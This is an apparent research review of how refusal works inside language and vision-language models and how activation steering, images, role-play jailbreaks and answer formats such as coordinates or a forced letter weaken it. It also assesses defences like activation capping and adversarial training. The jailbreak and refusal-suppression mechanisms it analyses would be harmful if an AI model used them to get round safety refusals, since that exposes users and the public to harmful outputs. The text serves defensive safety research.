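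Noise can even be part of a defence against jailbreaks. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the input embeddings and aggregated the results for each output token. A prompt optimized to prevent refusal may depend on exact values that noise disturbs, while aggregation limits the noise's other harmful effects. Whether noise weakens refusal therefore depends on where it is added and what the prompt contains.

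An experiment could separate the explanations by adding the same random vectors at one layer and one value of $c$, with both their original and reversed signs, and either to the tokens of the request only or to the later tokens only. If a vector breaks refusal on the same requests with both signs, overlap can't be the cause. If it works only when added to the request, it probably disrupts the recognition of harm. Measuring the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues read at the end of the request would test this directly, because the signal should then drop when the model complies.

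To test for dilution, the researcher would also restore the activation's original cosine with the refusal direction after adding the vector, at that layer and every later one. If refusal returned, this would show that the vector had worked by weakening the refusal signal. Dilution could cause that weakening, but so could disrupted harm detection. Restoring the cosine only at the layer where the vector is added would help distinguish the two, because it should undo dilution of a signal already present but not replace a signal that later layers fail to write.

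## Whether ordinary inputs move activations out of their usual range

Adding a vector or noise to activations requires access to a model's weights. Most people can only send a model text or images, so the perturbation experiments would have little bearing on ordinary use if no text or image had a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt produces. They conclude that steering can stop a model from refusing without this being evidence that a prompt could do the same.

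### What the theorem assumes and proves

The theorem builds on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. "Almost surely" refers to the model's random starting weights, which must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. The result still holds after any finite number of training steps. It also requires the MLP's nonlinear function to be real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Tanh, GELU and the SiLU used in Llama-style models all meet this condition.

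Adding a random steering vector $v$ at one layer turns a prompt token's activation $h$ into $h + v$. This equals the natural activation $h'$ of some other prompt only if $v = h' - h$. Prompts supply only countably many such differences, so if $v$ is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any other prompt produces $h + v$ is zero.

Difference-in-means vectors need a longer proof because they depend on the same weights as the activations. Mishra and colleagues assume that prompt lengths vary and that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a class. They say practical datasets meet these conditions, but chat-formatted prompts usually don't, because they all begin with the same formatting tokens. Researchers also often compute refusal directions at template tokens that are identical in every prompt. The gap looks repairable. One case of the proof uses simplified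 weights that turn each activation into its token's embedding. With these weights, if all prompts end in the same token, the two class averages are equal, so $v$ is zero, and the two activations being compared still differ.

Choosing $v = h' - h$ forces a match at one token, but a third theorem shows that the activations almost surely differ at the next token if the same vector also acts there. A fixed vector therefore can't reproduce another prompt's whole sequence of activations.

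### How close a prompt needs to come

The theorem rules out only exact matches with steered activations, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come. Their theory also does not account for rounding, although a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B gave similar results in their experiments.

A rough count suggests the answer depends on how many directions matter. A model with 128,000 vocabulary items has about $10^{102}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Placing a point within distance $R/2$ of everywhere in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ takes at least $2^d$ points, or about $10^{1233}$ in 4,096 dimensions. Short prompts therefore can't come even this close to most points in activation space. But refusal seems to depend much more on some directions than on others. Along five directions, $10^{102}$ prompts could in principle match almost any combination of projections within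 the range that text covers. For refusal, it matters whether a prompt can produce the same refusal component as steering, even if the rest of the activation differs.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues steered three small models, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, away from refusal or towards an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each kind of steering. They then searched for prompts that would produce the same activations without steering, mainly with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

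With unsteered activations, the distance to the correct token was close to zero, and SipIt recovered the prompts. With steered activations, all candidates were far away, and SipIt found no match even for the first token. The nearest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt, and the unsteered model responded to that prompt as usual.

This result is less informative than it looks. With steering strength $\lambda$, the squared distance from the steered activation to a natural activation $h'$ is

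$$\|h + \lambda v - h'\|^2 = \|h - h'\|^2 + 2\lambda\langle h - h', v\rangle + \lambda^2\|v\|^2$$

For the original token, $h' = h$, so the distance is the length of the added vector. Another token is nearer only if the middle term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. A refusal direction has little to do with which token is at a given position, so the original token should stay nearest even under strong steering. SipIt also keeps the prompt's length fixed and starts from the first token, whereas the refusal signal is strongest at the template tokens after the request. SipIt would therefore miss a differently worded prompt whose activations matched only at those template tokens.

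A second test allowed longer prompts, with up to 64 example exchanges before the request. With many examples, Llama refused less often, but its activations were further from the steered activations than they were without examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering and examples weaken refusal by different mechanisms. However, they measured distance over all coordinates. For example, steering might move an activation 5 units along the refusal direction, while the examples move it the same 5 units and another 12 in perpendicular directions. The two results would have identical refusal components but be 12 units apart, while the original activation would be only 5 units from the steered one. Comparing projections on the refusal direction would be a better test.

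Steering and examples could also have the same effect on behaviour without producing similar activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models both as changes in how strongly a model favours a concept. Steering changes the prior, and examples add evidence:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{evidence ratio})$$

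Increasing either term has the same effect on the total. Mishra and colleagues object that the internal states still differ, but that difference is compatible with this account.

Their comparison of attacks is more useful in practice. Llama 3 8B complied with 93 percent of 572 harmful requests under a simple text-only attack and 99 percent under steering. A version that other researchers had trained to behave safely under perturbed activations complied with 0 percent under the text attack and 91 percent under steering. Steering can therefore work on a model that resists a particular text attack, although other prompts might still succeed. But training with perturbed activations seems to have protected the model against the text attack, so the two kinds of failure are probably related.

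### Images shift the average activation

An encoder turns an image into a series of vectors that the language model processes alongside the token embeddings. These vectors don't come from the model's vocabulary, and the theorem covers only text tokens, so images might be able to move activations in ways that text can't.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared requests containing images with versions that replaced the images with captions. In the middle layers of two early vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a linear classifier separated harmful from harmless text requests with about 90 percent accuracy. On requests with images, its accuracy fell to about 60 percent, mainly because it classed about 70 percent of the harmful ones as harmless. A classifier trained on image requests reached only about 65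 percent.

A shift in the average activation could explain the first drop, because it would move harmful requests across the classifier's boundary. It can't easily explain the second drop, because a newly trained classifier can adjust its boundary. In these models, images seem to have both shifted the average activation and made harmful requests harder to distinguish from harmless ones.

Zou and colleagues also measured the direction of the shift. Its cosine similarity with the direction from harmful to harmless text was above 0.7 for requests the model answered and below 0.2 for requests it refused. Even blank images moved activations towards the harmless side, so some of the shift comes from the presence of an image rather than its content. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes images as shifting requests along the refusal direction towards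 the permissible side.

To correct for this, Zou and colleagues remove the part of the shift that lies along the text-derived direction $s$:

$$\hat x = x_{\text{image}} - \mathrm{proj}_s(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}})$$

The correction lowered LLaVA's compliance rate on one set of harmful image requests from 69 to 40 percent and barely changed its scores on visual tasks. The model complied with 49 percent of the text-only versions, so the correction did more than cancel the effect of the image. The captions may have made the harm more explicit than the original text did.

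D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, seem to find the opposite shift in newer models. Activations from both safe and unsafe images had a large positive projection on the refusal direction, most clearly in Gemma 3 4B. This may be compatible with Zou and colleagues' finding because the two papers use different reference points. For example, if harmful text had a projection of 10, harmless text 4, and images of either kind 6, the images' projections would be above zero, as D'Incà and colleagues report. But a harmful request would have a projection of 6 as an image and 10 as text, which is the shift towards the harmless side that Zou and colleagues report.

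D'Incà and colleagues estimate the shared visual component by averaging activations over 128 randomly coloured images, then subtract this average before computing cosines. This greatly improves their separation score, which is the average cosine of unsafe images with the refusal direction minus that of safe images. But subtracting the same vector from every activation can't change the difference between their projections onto the refusal direction. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0), a safe image at (60, 80) and an unsafe one at (64, 80) have cosines of 0.60 and 0.62. After subtracting an average of (62, 79), the activations are (−2, 1) and (2, 1), with cosines of −0.89 and 0.89. The projections differ by 4 in both cases, so the original activations already contained the information that separates the images. Subtracting the average moves the zero point and removes the large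 shared component that made the two activations point in similar directions.

The zero point matters because the researchers' method strengthens refusal only when an activation's projection is positive. The table gives the percentage of safe and unsafe images that each model refused to describe.

| Model | No steering (safe / unsafe) | Steering without subtraction | Steering with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
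| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Without subtraction, Molmo2 refused nearly everything, as one would expect if almost every image has a positive projection. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128, so the shared component must be fairly constant. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, from 51 to 38 percent.

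The unsteered models described almost all the safe images, even when the activations had a large projection on the refusal direction. A large projection therefore doesn't cause refusal by itself, which fits Marshall and colleagues' argument that refusal needs a reference point other than zero. The result also means that a range calibrated on text could flag harmless images as unusual. In these experiments, the shared mean moved along the refusal direction, and neither team tested whether a change in norm contributed.

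### Refusal vectors that depend on the request

A fixed refusal vector carries over any shift that an image has caused. If the image moves an activation by $\delta$, adding a vector computed from text gives a result that is still off by $\delta$. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, avoid this by computing a separate vector for each request. They average the last-layer activations that unsafe text requests produce at the start of the reply, which gives a prototype $\mu_p$. The refusal vector runs from the current activation $h$ to that prototype, and a risk score $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength:

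$$h' = h + \rho\,(\mu_p - h) = (1-\rho)\,h + \rho\,\mu_p$$

At full strength, the result is the prototype, so any shift caused by the image disappears. At lower strengths, each coordinate lies between its original value and its value in the prototype, and the norm can't exceed the larger of the two norms. The method therefore avoids extreme values by construction, whereas adding a fixed vector can produce them.

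Park and colleagues also asked why LLaVA-1.5-7B misses harm in images. They paired one question with pictures of either ordinary or dangerous objects, then measured how well the activations separated the two groups:

$$(\mu_s - \mu_u)^\top(\Sigma_s + \Sigma_u + \epsilon I)^{-1}(\mu_s - \mu_u)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the averages for safe and unsafe images, $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ are the covariance matrices, and $\epsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. A shift common to both groups cancels out, so a low value reflects a weak distinction between them. The value was low in most layers, and the model's attention to the objects was weak. Adding a short text description of the image increased both the separation and the attention. This failure doesn't require activations far from their usual range, only similar activations for dangerous and ordinary objects.

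The full method lowered LLaVA's compliance rate on one benchmark from 47 to 8 percent without affecting its general abilities, but steering contributed little to the drop. Adding the image description and a safety instruction to the prompt lowered the rate to 7 percent without any steering. Steering mainly let the model answer harmless requests from their original prompts, which restored the helpfulness that the safety instruction had reduced. Because steering acts on the last layer for only three tokens, it may do little more than select the opening words of a refusal.

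### Answer formats that suppress refusal

Text alone can also weaken the refusal signal. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial prompts in five models suppress the components that produce refusal and move activations towards those of safe prompts.

The required form of the answer can also have a large effect on refusal. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair used the same image and question, but one asked for a text answer and the other for a location in the image, as a point or a box. Averaged over five models, asking for a location instead of text lowered refusal from 63 to 19 percent for direct harm, from 76 to 17 percent for social bias and from 44 to 13 percent for physical safety.

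The lack of an obvious way to refuse with coordinates explains only part of this. When a system prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B that it could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates, its refusal rate rose from 10 to 40 percent for location requests involving direct harm but fell from 15 to 12 percent for those involving social bias. VisionReasoner-7B's written reasoning supported refusal in 65 percent of the social-bias cases, but the model still marked a target in more than 99 percent. As in the work of Zhao and colleagues, recognizing harm did not reliably lead to refusal.

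Training on refusals in text form lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for location requests to between 0 and 3 percent, while training on refusals in location form raised refusal in both formats. Shayegani and colleagues found that their full training mixture moved harmful requests along the refusal direction, most strongly for location requests, and left harmless requests near their reference point. This suggests that location requests originally had too small a refusal component. The failure seems to come from a gap in what refusal training covered and doesn't require activations with an unusual norm.

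*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) reports a similar effect in text-only models. It compares questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with open-ended versions made by removing the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions it usually refused in open-ended form. The cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter, which lowered the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05 on these questions. Listing the options and describing the question as multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

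The researchers then compared layer 11 activations at the marker that ends the user's turn. The values below are the activations' cosines with the refusal direction.

| Prompt | Cosine in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Usually refused questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, answered with a letter | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

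In Qwen3-8B, the difference was in the same direction but weak, with all values for the test questions close to zero.

Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they ablated the ten attention heads that most favoured answer letters in Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from below 0.01 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. This is evidence that the two compete over the next word, but when the letters' scores fall, softmax raises the probability of every other token, not just refusal. The ablated heads are also in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the low cosine in layer 11.

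Dilution is an unlikely cause of that low cosine. An activation would have to become about 3.2 times longer for its cosine to fall from 0.115 to 0.036 with the refusal component unchanged. In the Llama models that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, the norm of the last prompt token typically varied by less than 10 percent. Most of the drop must therefore come from a smaller refusal component. The drop changes the activation's angle with the refusal direction by only 4.5 degrees and leaves its cosine close to that of a harmless prompt.

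## Whether holding activations in range preserves refusal

If refusal fails because activations leave their usual range, keeping them inside it should make models refuse again. Two defences do roughly this. One keeps the projection on a single direction above a threshold, and the other limits individual coordinates. Both make models safer, but they define the range using examples of safe behaviour, so they may work by pushing activations towards that behaviour rather than simply keeping them in range.

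### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied where a model's default assistant character lies among the characters it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model took on the role, then found the direction along which these averages varied most. This direction ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with practical roles such as analyst and consultant towards one end and fantastical ones such as ghost and bard towards the other.

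On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant is 0.03 from the practical end. On each of the next nine directions, it is at least 0.27 from either end. A model that drifts away from the assistant therefore moves towards the middle of the range for role play, where its activations are unusual for an assistant but may be ordinary for a model playing a character.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average assistant activation and the average activation over the roles. Its cosine with the leading direction of variation is above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. In Gemma, the leading direction has a cosine of 0.93 with the base model's leading direction, so most of this structure exists before developers train the model to refuse.

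To see when models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models mostly stayed in the assistant's range when helping with code or writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in a model's position, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

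Long coding sessions can also cause drift, which *ContextEcho* (2026) found to be substantial in some of the 23 frontier models it tested. The paper assessed the models' replies, so it doesn't show whether their activations moved.

Position on the axis also partly predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had models play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked them one of 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position during the first reply and the rate of harmful second replies was 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains 15 to 27 percent of the variance. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Models playing angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end, but those playing demons gave more harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't determine whether a model answers harmfully. The role instruction also stays in the conversation and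 could cause both the distance and the harmful answers.

### Harmless answers without refusals

Lu and colleagues then added vectors along the axis while the models processed jailbreaks that told them to play a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful responses in 65 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same questions without the jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful responses but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases, the model still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. For example, when Llama played an environmental extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested organizing boycotts and reporting concerns to regulators.

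Harmful responses can therefore fall without refusal returning, which fits the geometry. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found cosines of −0.12 and −0.06 between the refusal direction and an Assistant Axis in a Llama and a Qwen model, respectively. In the Llama model, moving an activation 10 units towards the assistant would lower its projection on the refusal direction by about 1 unit. Any increase in refusal must come from how later layers process the change.

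### Activation capping

Activation capping raises the projection on the axis to a threshold wherever it is lower. 

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and reserves "cap" for an upper limit.

Lu and colleagues had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Harmful responses to the character-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent, and scores did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If the uncapped rates were similar to those in the steering experiment, about 26 to 35 percent of responses were still harmful with capping. The researchers chose the layers and threshold based on these same measures, so the effect on new prompts may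 be smaller.

In one conversation, a user asked Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and its projection fell below the assistant's usual range as it answered unethical requests. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to that range without any intervention. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns. Returning to the range may have helped, though it didn't guarantee refusal, and the difference between the requests could also explain the change.

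The threshold also changes ordinary activations, not just unusual ones. Lu and colleagues report that the 25th percentile, which worked best, is close to the average projection for ordinary assistant replies. A floor at that average raises about half of the activations in such replies. If the projections follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average rises by about $0.4\sigma$, and the method has no upper limit to offset the rise. Capping would therefore push activations further towards the assistant than usual, even when the model is already behaving well.

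The 25th percentile is a puzzling position for the assistant's average, because the sample consists mostly of replies in other characters and the assistant lies near the top of the axis. Three quarters of the sample would have to be more assistant-like than the average assistant reply. Individual replies vary more than role averages, which may explain part of the mismatch. The numbers would also make sense if Lu and colleagues counted percentiles down from the assistant end. The floor would then raise three quarters of the sample instead of one quarter, and capping would be a much stronger intervention than described.

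### The safety boundary and random shifts

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, limit coordinates instead of one projection. They first mapped the last-token activations of Vicuna-7B, an older chat model built on Llama, for 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 plain harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks produced by seven methods. Earlier studies often used about 100 prompts or fewer, and Gao and colleagues argue that this is why those studies disagreed. For example, jailbreaks in layer 14 appeared to lie between harmless and harmful prompts when they plotted 60 prompts of each type, but clustered on the harmful side when they plotted 500 of each.

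In the full maps, plain harmful requests form a cluster and most jailbreaks lie outside it. Gao and colleagues call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary. They also report that harmful and harmless activations overlap, and that in most layers no straight line separates them. But the maps have only two dimensions, chosen to preserve distances between prompts. A refusal direction that contributes little to those distances could separate the two groups perfectly and still not show up on the map.

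Gao and colleagues shifted activations by a distance $r$ in a random direction to test whether leaving the cluster weakens refusal. Without a shift, the model refused more than 99 percent of harmful requests. As $r$ increased, refusal fell gradually and then sharply. In layer 0, the sharp drop came at a distance of 10 to 20. They take the distance with the steepest drop as an estimate of the boundary. This distance grows with depth, so they conclude that the boundary expands in later layers.

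This conclusion doesn't follow, because they don't divide the distance by the average norm at each layer, which usually grows with depth. Suppose refusal always fails at $c = 0.5$. In a model with the norms that Tuomi measured in Phi-2, the boundary would be at a distance of 13 in layer 2 and 66 in layer 28, although refusal would be equally robust in both. The distance in Vicuna may grow only because the norms do.

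The sharp drop is also ambiguous, because Gao and colleagues recognize refusals by stock phrases and so count gibberish as a failure to refuse. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, ordinary activations have a norm of about 13, and early layers usually have shorter ones. If Vicuna is similar, a shift of 10 to 20 in layer 0 is at least as long as the activation and could easily damage the output.

One example also fits poorly with a boundary at a fixed distance. With shifts in layer 1, Vicuna refused a request at $r = 5$, complied at 30, refused again at 80, and began a slide presentation on the subject at 100. The refusal at 80 was a fragment that started with a comma. Differences between random directions could explain the reversal, but then direction would matter as well as distance.

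### Limiting each coordinate

Activation Boundary Defense, the method Gao and colleagues built on this idea, replaces a coordinate's value $x$ with

$$x' = \mu + \alpha \tanh(\beta(x - \mu))$$

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new value stays within $\alpha$ of the centre $\mu$. With $\mu = 0$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.197 and a value of 20 becomes almost exactly 1.

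Gao and colleagues describe the method as leaving ordinary values nearly unchanged. Near the centre, however, the formula is approximately

$$x' \approx \mu + \alpha\beta\,(x - \mu)$$

so it preserves small deviations only if $\alpha\beta$ is close to 1. Their search for good settings starts from $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, which would halve every small deviation. A third setting limits the share of coordinates that the method changes.

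They compute $\mu$ from 400 harmful requests, and the method's effect depends heavily on whether each coordinate has its own $\mu$ or all coordinates in a layer share one. The notation suggests a shared value, but the paper isn't explicit. With separate values, the method pulls activations towards those of the average harmful request, which Vicuna normally refuses. If $\alpha$ were very small and applied to every coordinate, every prompt's activations would approach that average. The method would then add a refusal signal as well as keep activations in their normal range.

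A shared $\mu$ carries almost no information about harm, but it could still strengthen refusal by shrinking outlier dimensions. In an activation with 4,095 coordinates of size 0.2 and one of 20, limiting the large one to 1 reverses its dilution of the others, making them 1.85 times as large after RMSNorm, including any refusal component they hold. If refusal became stronger this way, that would be evidence that extreme values can hide a refusal signal, but the range would matter only through its effect on that signal.

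The tuning also favoured refusal. An automatic search chose the layers and settings, with 80 percent of its score coming from refusals of jailbreak prompts and 20 percent from using few layers. The score did not reward staying close to normal activations or answering harmless requests. Gao and colleagues cite the chosen layers as confirmation that early and middle layers are the most vulnerable. But the search started with layers 2 and 12 switched on, and its selection for Llama 2 included both.

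For 50 harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of responses that contained a refusal phrase. GCG optimizes a suffix, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, PAIR has another model rewrite the request, and DeepInception embeds it in layers of fiction.

| Prompts | Vicuna-7B, no defence | Vicuna-7B, defended | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
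| GCG | 4 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| AutoDAN | 6 | 44 | 98 | 100 |
| PAIR | 30 | 76 | 72 | 92 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 58 | 74 | 100 |

Gao and colleagues report an average defence success rate of over 98 percent, with less than a 2 percent effect on general abilities. The claim about general abilities fits their test of Vicuna, whose average answer quality rose slightly, from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5. The 98 percent figure fits Llama 2 but not Vicuna, whose defence success rate averaged 70 percent over the four jailbreak methods in the table. On a larger set of 520 requests and a different mix of methods, Vicuna averaged 87 percent, but only 21 percent against AutoDAN.

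Those failures are some of the best evidence on whether being in range is enough to produce refusal. To check that the defence worked as intended, Gao and colleagues drew a sphere around 80 percent of Vicuna's activations from harmful requests. Less than 40 percent of jailbreak activations were inside the sphere without the defence, and all of them were with it, for every type of jailbreak. Yet the defended model failed to refuse 79 percent of the AutoDAN prompts in the larger test. By this measure, an activation can evidently lie among those of refused requests without leading to a refusal. Gao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to Vicuna's lack of dedicated safety training, an explanation that implies a normal range helps only if the model has learned to refuse within it.

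### Training models to refuse despite disturbances

Instead of keeping activations in range, developers can train models to refuse when activations leave it. Gu and colleagues did this with random noise. An earlier method, latent adversarial training, searches for the most damaging disturbance of a limited size. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, look for vectors $\delta$ that make a harmful answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible, then adjust the weights $\theta$ to make a safe answer $y$ likely anyway:

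$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_\theta(h + \delta,\ \tilde y), \qquad \min_\theta\, L_\theta(h + \delta^*,\ y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model assigns an answer high probability, and $\epsilon$ limits the length of the disturbance. In Llama 2 7B, the researchers disturbed the prompt's activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate $\epsilon$ for each layer.

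In Llama 3 8B, the combined method cut the success rate of attacks that begin the model's reply with compliant text from 49 to 7 percent, and the success rate of optimized suffixes from 20 to 1 percent. Refusal training alone lowered them to 14 and 4 percent. The combined method also disturbed the input embeddings, so the additional improvement doesn't come only from the deeper layers. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried disturbances that aimed only to make the safe answer less likely, without aiming for a particular harmful one. These worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others, so the direction of the training disturbance matters as well as its size.

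Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, remove the refusal direction itself during training. They had observed that the cosine between activations and this direction falls markedly under adversarial prompts. A lower cosine could mean a smaller refusal component or a larger remainder, and they don't separate the two. Their method, DeepRefusal, imitates the effect by ablating the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

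$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\langle h_{l,t}, \hat r\rangle\,\hat r$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the component is removed in about a quarter of cases when $p = 0.5$. The model still learns to refuse harmful requests, even when its reply already begins with part of a harmful answer.

The following results are for Llama 3 8B, in percent. The first four columns of results are rates of harmful compliance, and the last is the rate of refusing harmless requests. "New direction" means a refusal direction recomputed after training.

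| $p$ | Optimized suffix | Request disguised as code | Original direction ablated | New direction ablated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 22.0 | 0.8 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The model in the first row is a control, trained on the same data without ablation. At $p = 0.3$, ablating the original direction no longer had much effect, but ablating the new one still led to compliance in 74 percent of cases, so training seems to have moved refusal to a different direction. Refusal survived ablating either direction only at $p = 0.5$ and above. It survived less well in Llama 2 7B, where ablating the new direction still led to compliance in 37 percent of cases.

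Ablation sets the projection on a model's original refusal direction to zero, which is outside the usual range for harmful requests. A model trained to refuse without that projection can still do so after ablation, so the usual projection is not necessary for refusal in such a model. Some of the protection may come from a general tendency to refuse, since over-refusal rises steadily with $p$. The protection also varies between models. In Mistral 7B, requests disguised as code still succeeded 74 percent of the time.

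Activation consistency training teaches a model to match its activations on a jailbreak prompt to those on the plain request inside it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 63 percent of cases before this training and in none after it. Against an attacker trained specifically to defeat each model, the success rate fell from 100 percent to 0 in Qwen3-8B and from 94 to 1 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. The model usually refuses the plain request, so matching the activations on that request restores the refusal signal along with all the other activations.

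### Normal range or safe direction

If a method holds activations in range but also moves them towards safe behaviour, its success can't show that range is what matters. A small loss of general ability doesn't settle the question either. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) pushes harmful prompts towards refusal without trying to restore a range. It learns a matrix $\Delta$ and adds $\lambda\Delta h$ to each activation $h$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. $\Delta h$ is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. This is possible because harmless activations have almost no component along some directions, so those directions can be used to distinguish harmful prompts. Sheng and colleagues report strong protection with general abilities largely intact, so a method can have both without keeping activations in range.

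The available evidence favours direction over range. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful responses by adding the Assistant Axis to every activation, with no limit on how far the projection could rise. In Vicuna, bringing jailbreak activations into the sphere of harmful ones often failed to restore refusal. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), subtracting a direction associated with the presence of an image improved safety, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left the results within 0.014 of those for the undefended model on every benchmark. This result doesn't rule out a benefit from keeping activations in range, because subtraction moves all activations, while a clamp moves only those outside its limits.

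Lu and colleagues also tried capping activations along the leading direction of variation among roles. This worked less well than capping along the Assistant Axis, but the two directions are so similar that the comparison provides little evidence about range in general. A better control would clamp activations equally hard along directions unrelated to safety.

For the control to constrain activations equally hard, it would have to match the average distance moved or the effect on the model's output. Using the same percentile isn't enough, because the distance also depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the projections. For normally distributed projections, a floor at the 25th percentile moves activations by $0.15\sigma$ on average. If $\sigma$ is 10 along the Assistant Axis and 1 along a random direction, the floor moves activations ten times as far along the axis as along the random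 direction.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests ordinary steering vectors against three such controls. The first is a random direction of the same length. The second is a difference-in-means vector computed after randomly swapping the examples' labels. This should be a closer match than a random direction, since its largest values tend to be in the coordinates where activations vary most. The third is a random direction scaled until it changes the model's next-token predictions about as much as the real vector does. None of the three came close to reproducing the effect of the real vectors.

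Control directions can also overlap slightly with the Assistant Axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for such overlap for features that move activations along a similar axis. It uses random features to estimate how much movement a given cosine with that axis produces by itself, and counts only the movement beyond that estimate. The same correction would show whether a control clamp works through its own direction or through its overlap with the Assistant Axis.

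The two explanations make different predictions about harmful responses:

| Intervention | If a normal range matters | If a safe direction matters |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on the Assistant Axis | Fewer | Fewer |
| Equally strong clamps on unrelated directions | Fewer | Little change |
| Clamps on everything except the axis and the refusal direction | Fewer | Little change |
| Push far beyond the usual range towards the assistant | More | Fewer, until the output breaks down |

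Refusals need a separate count in each case, because clamping the Assistant Axis could make answers harmless without making the model refuse.

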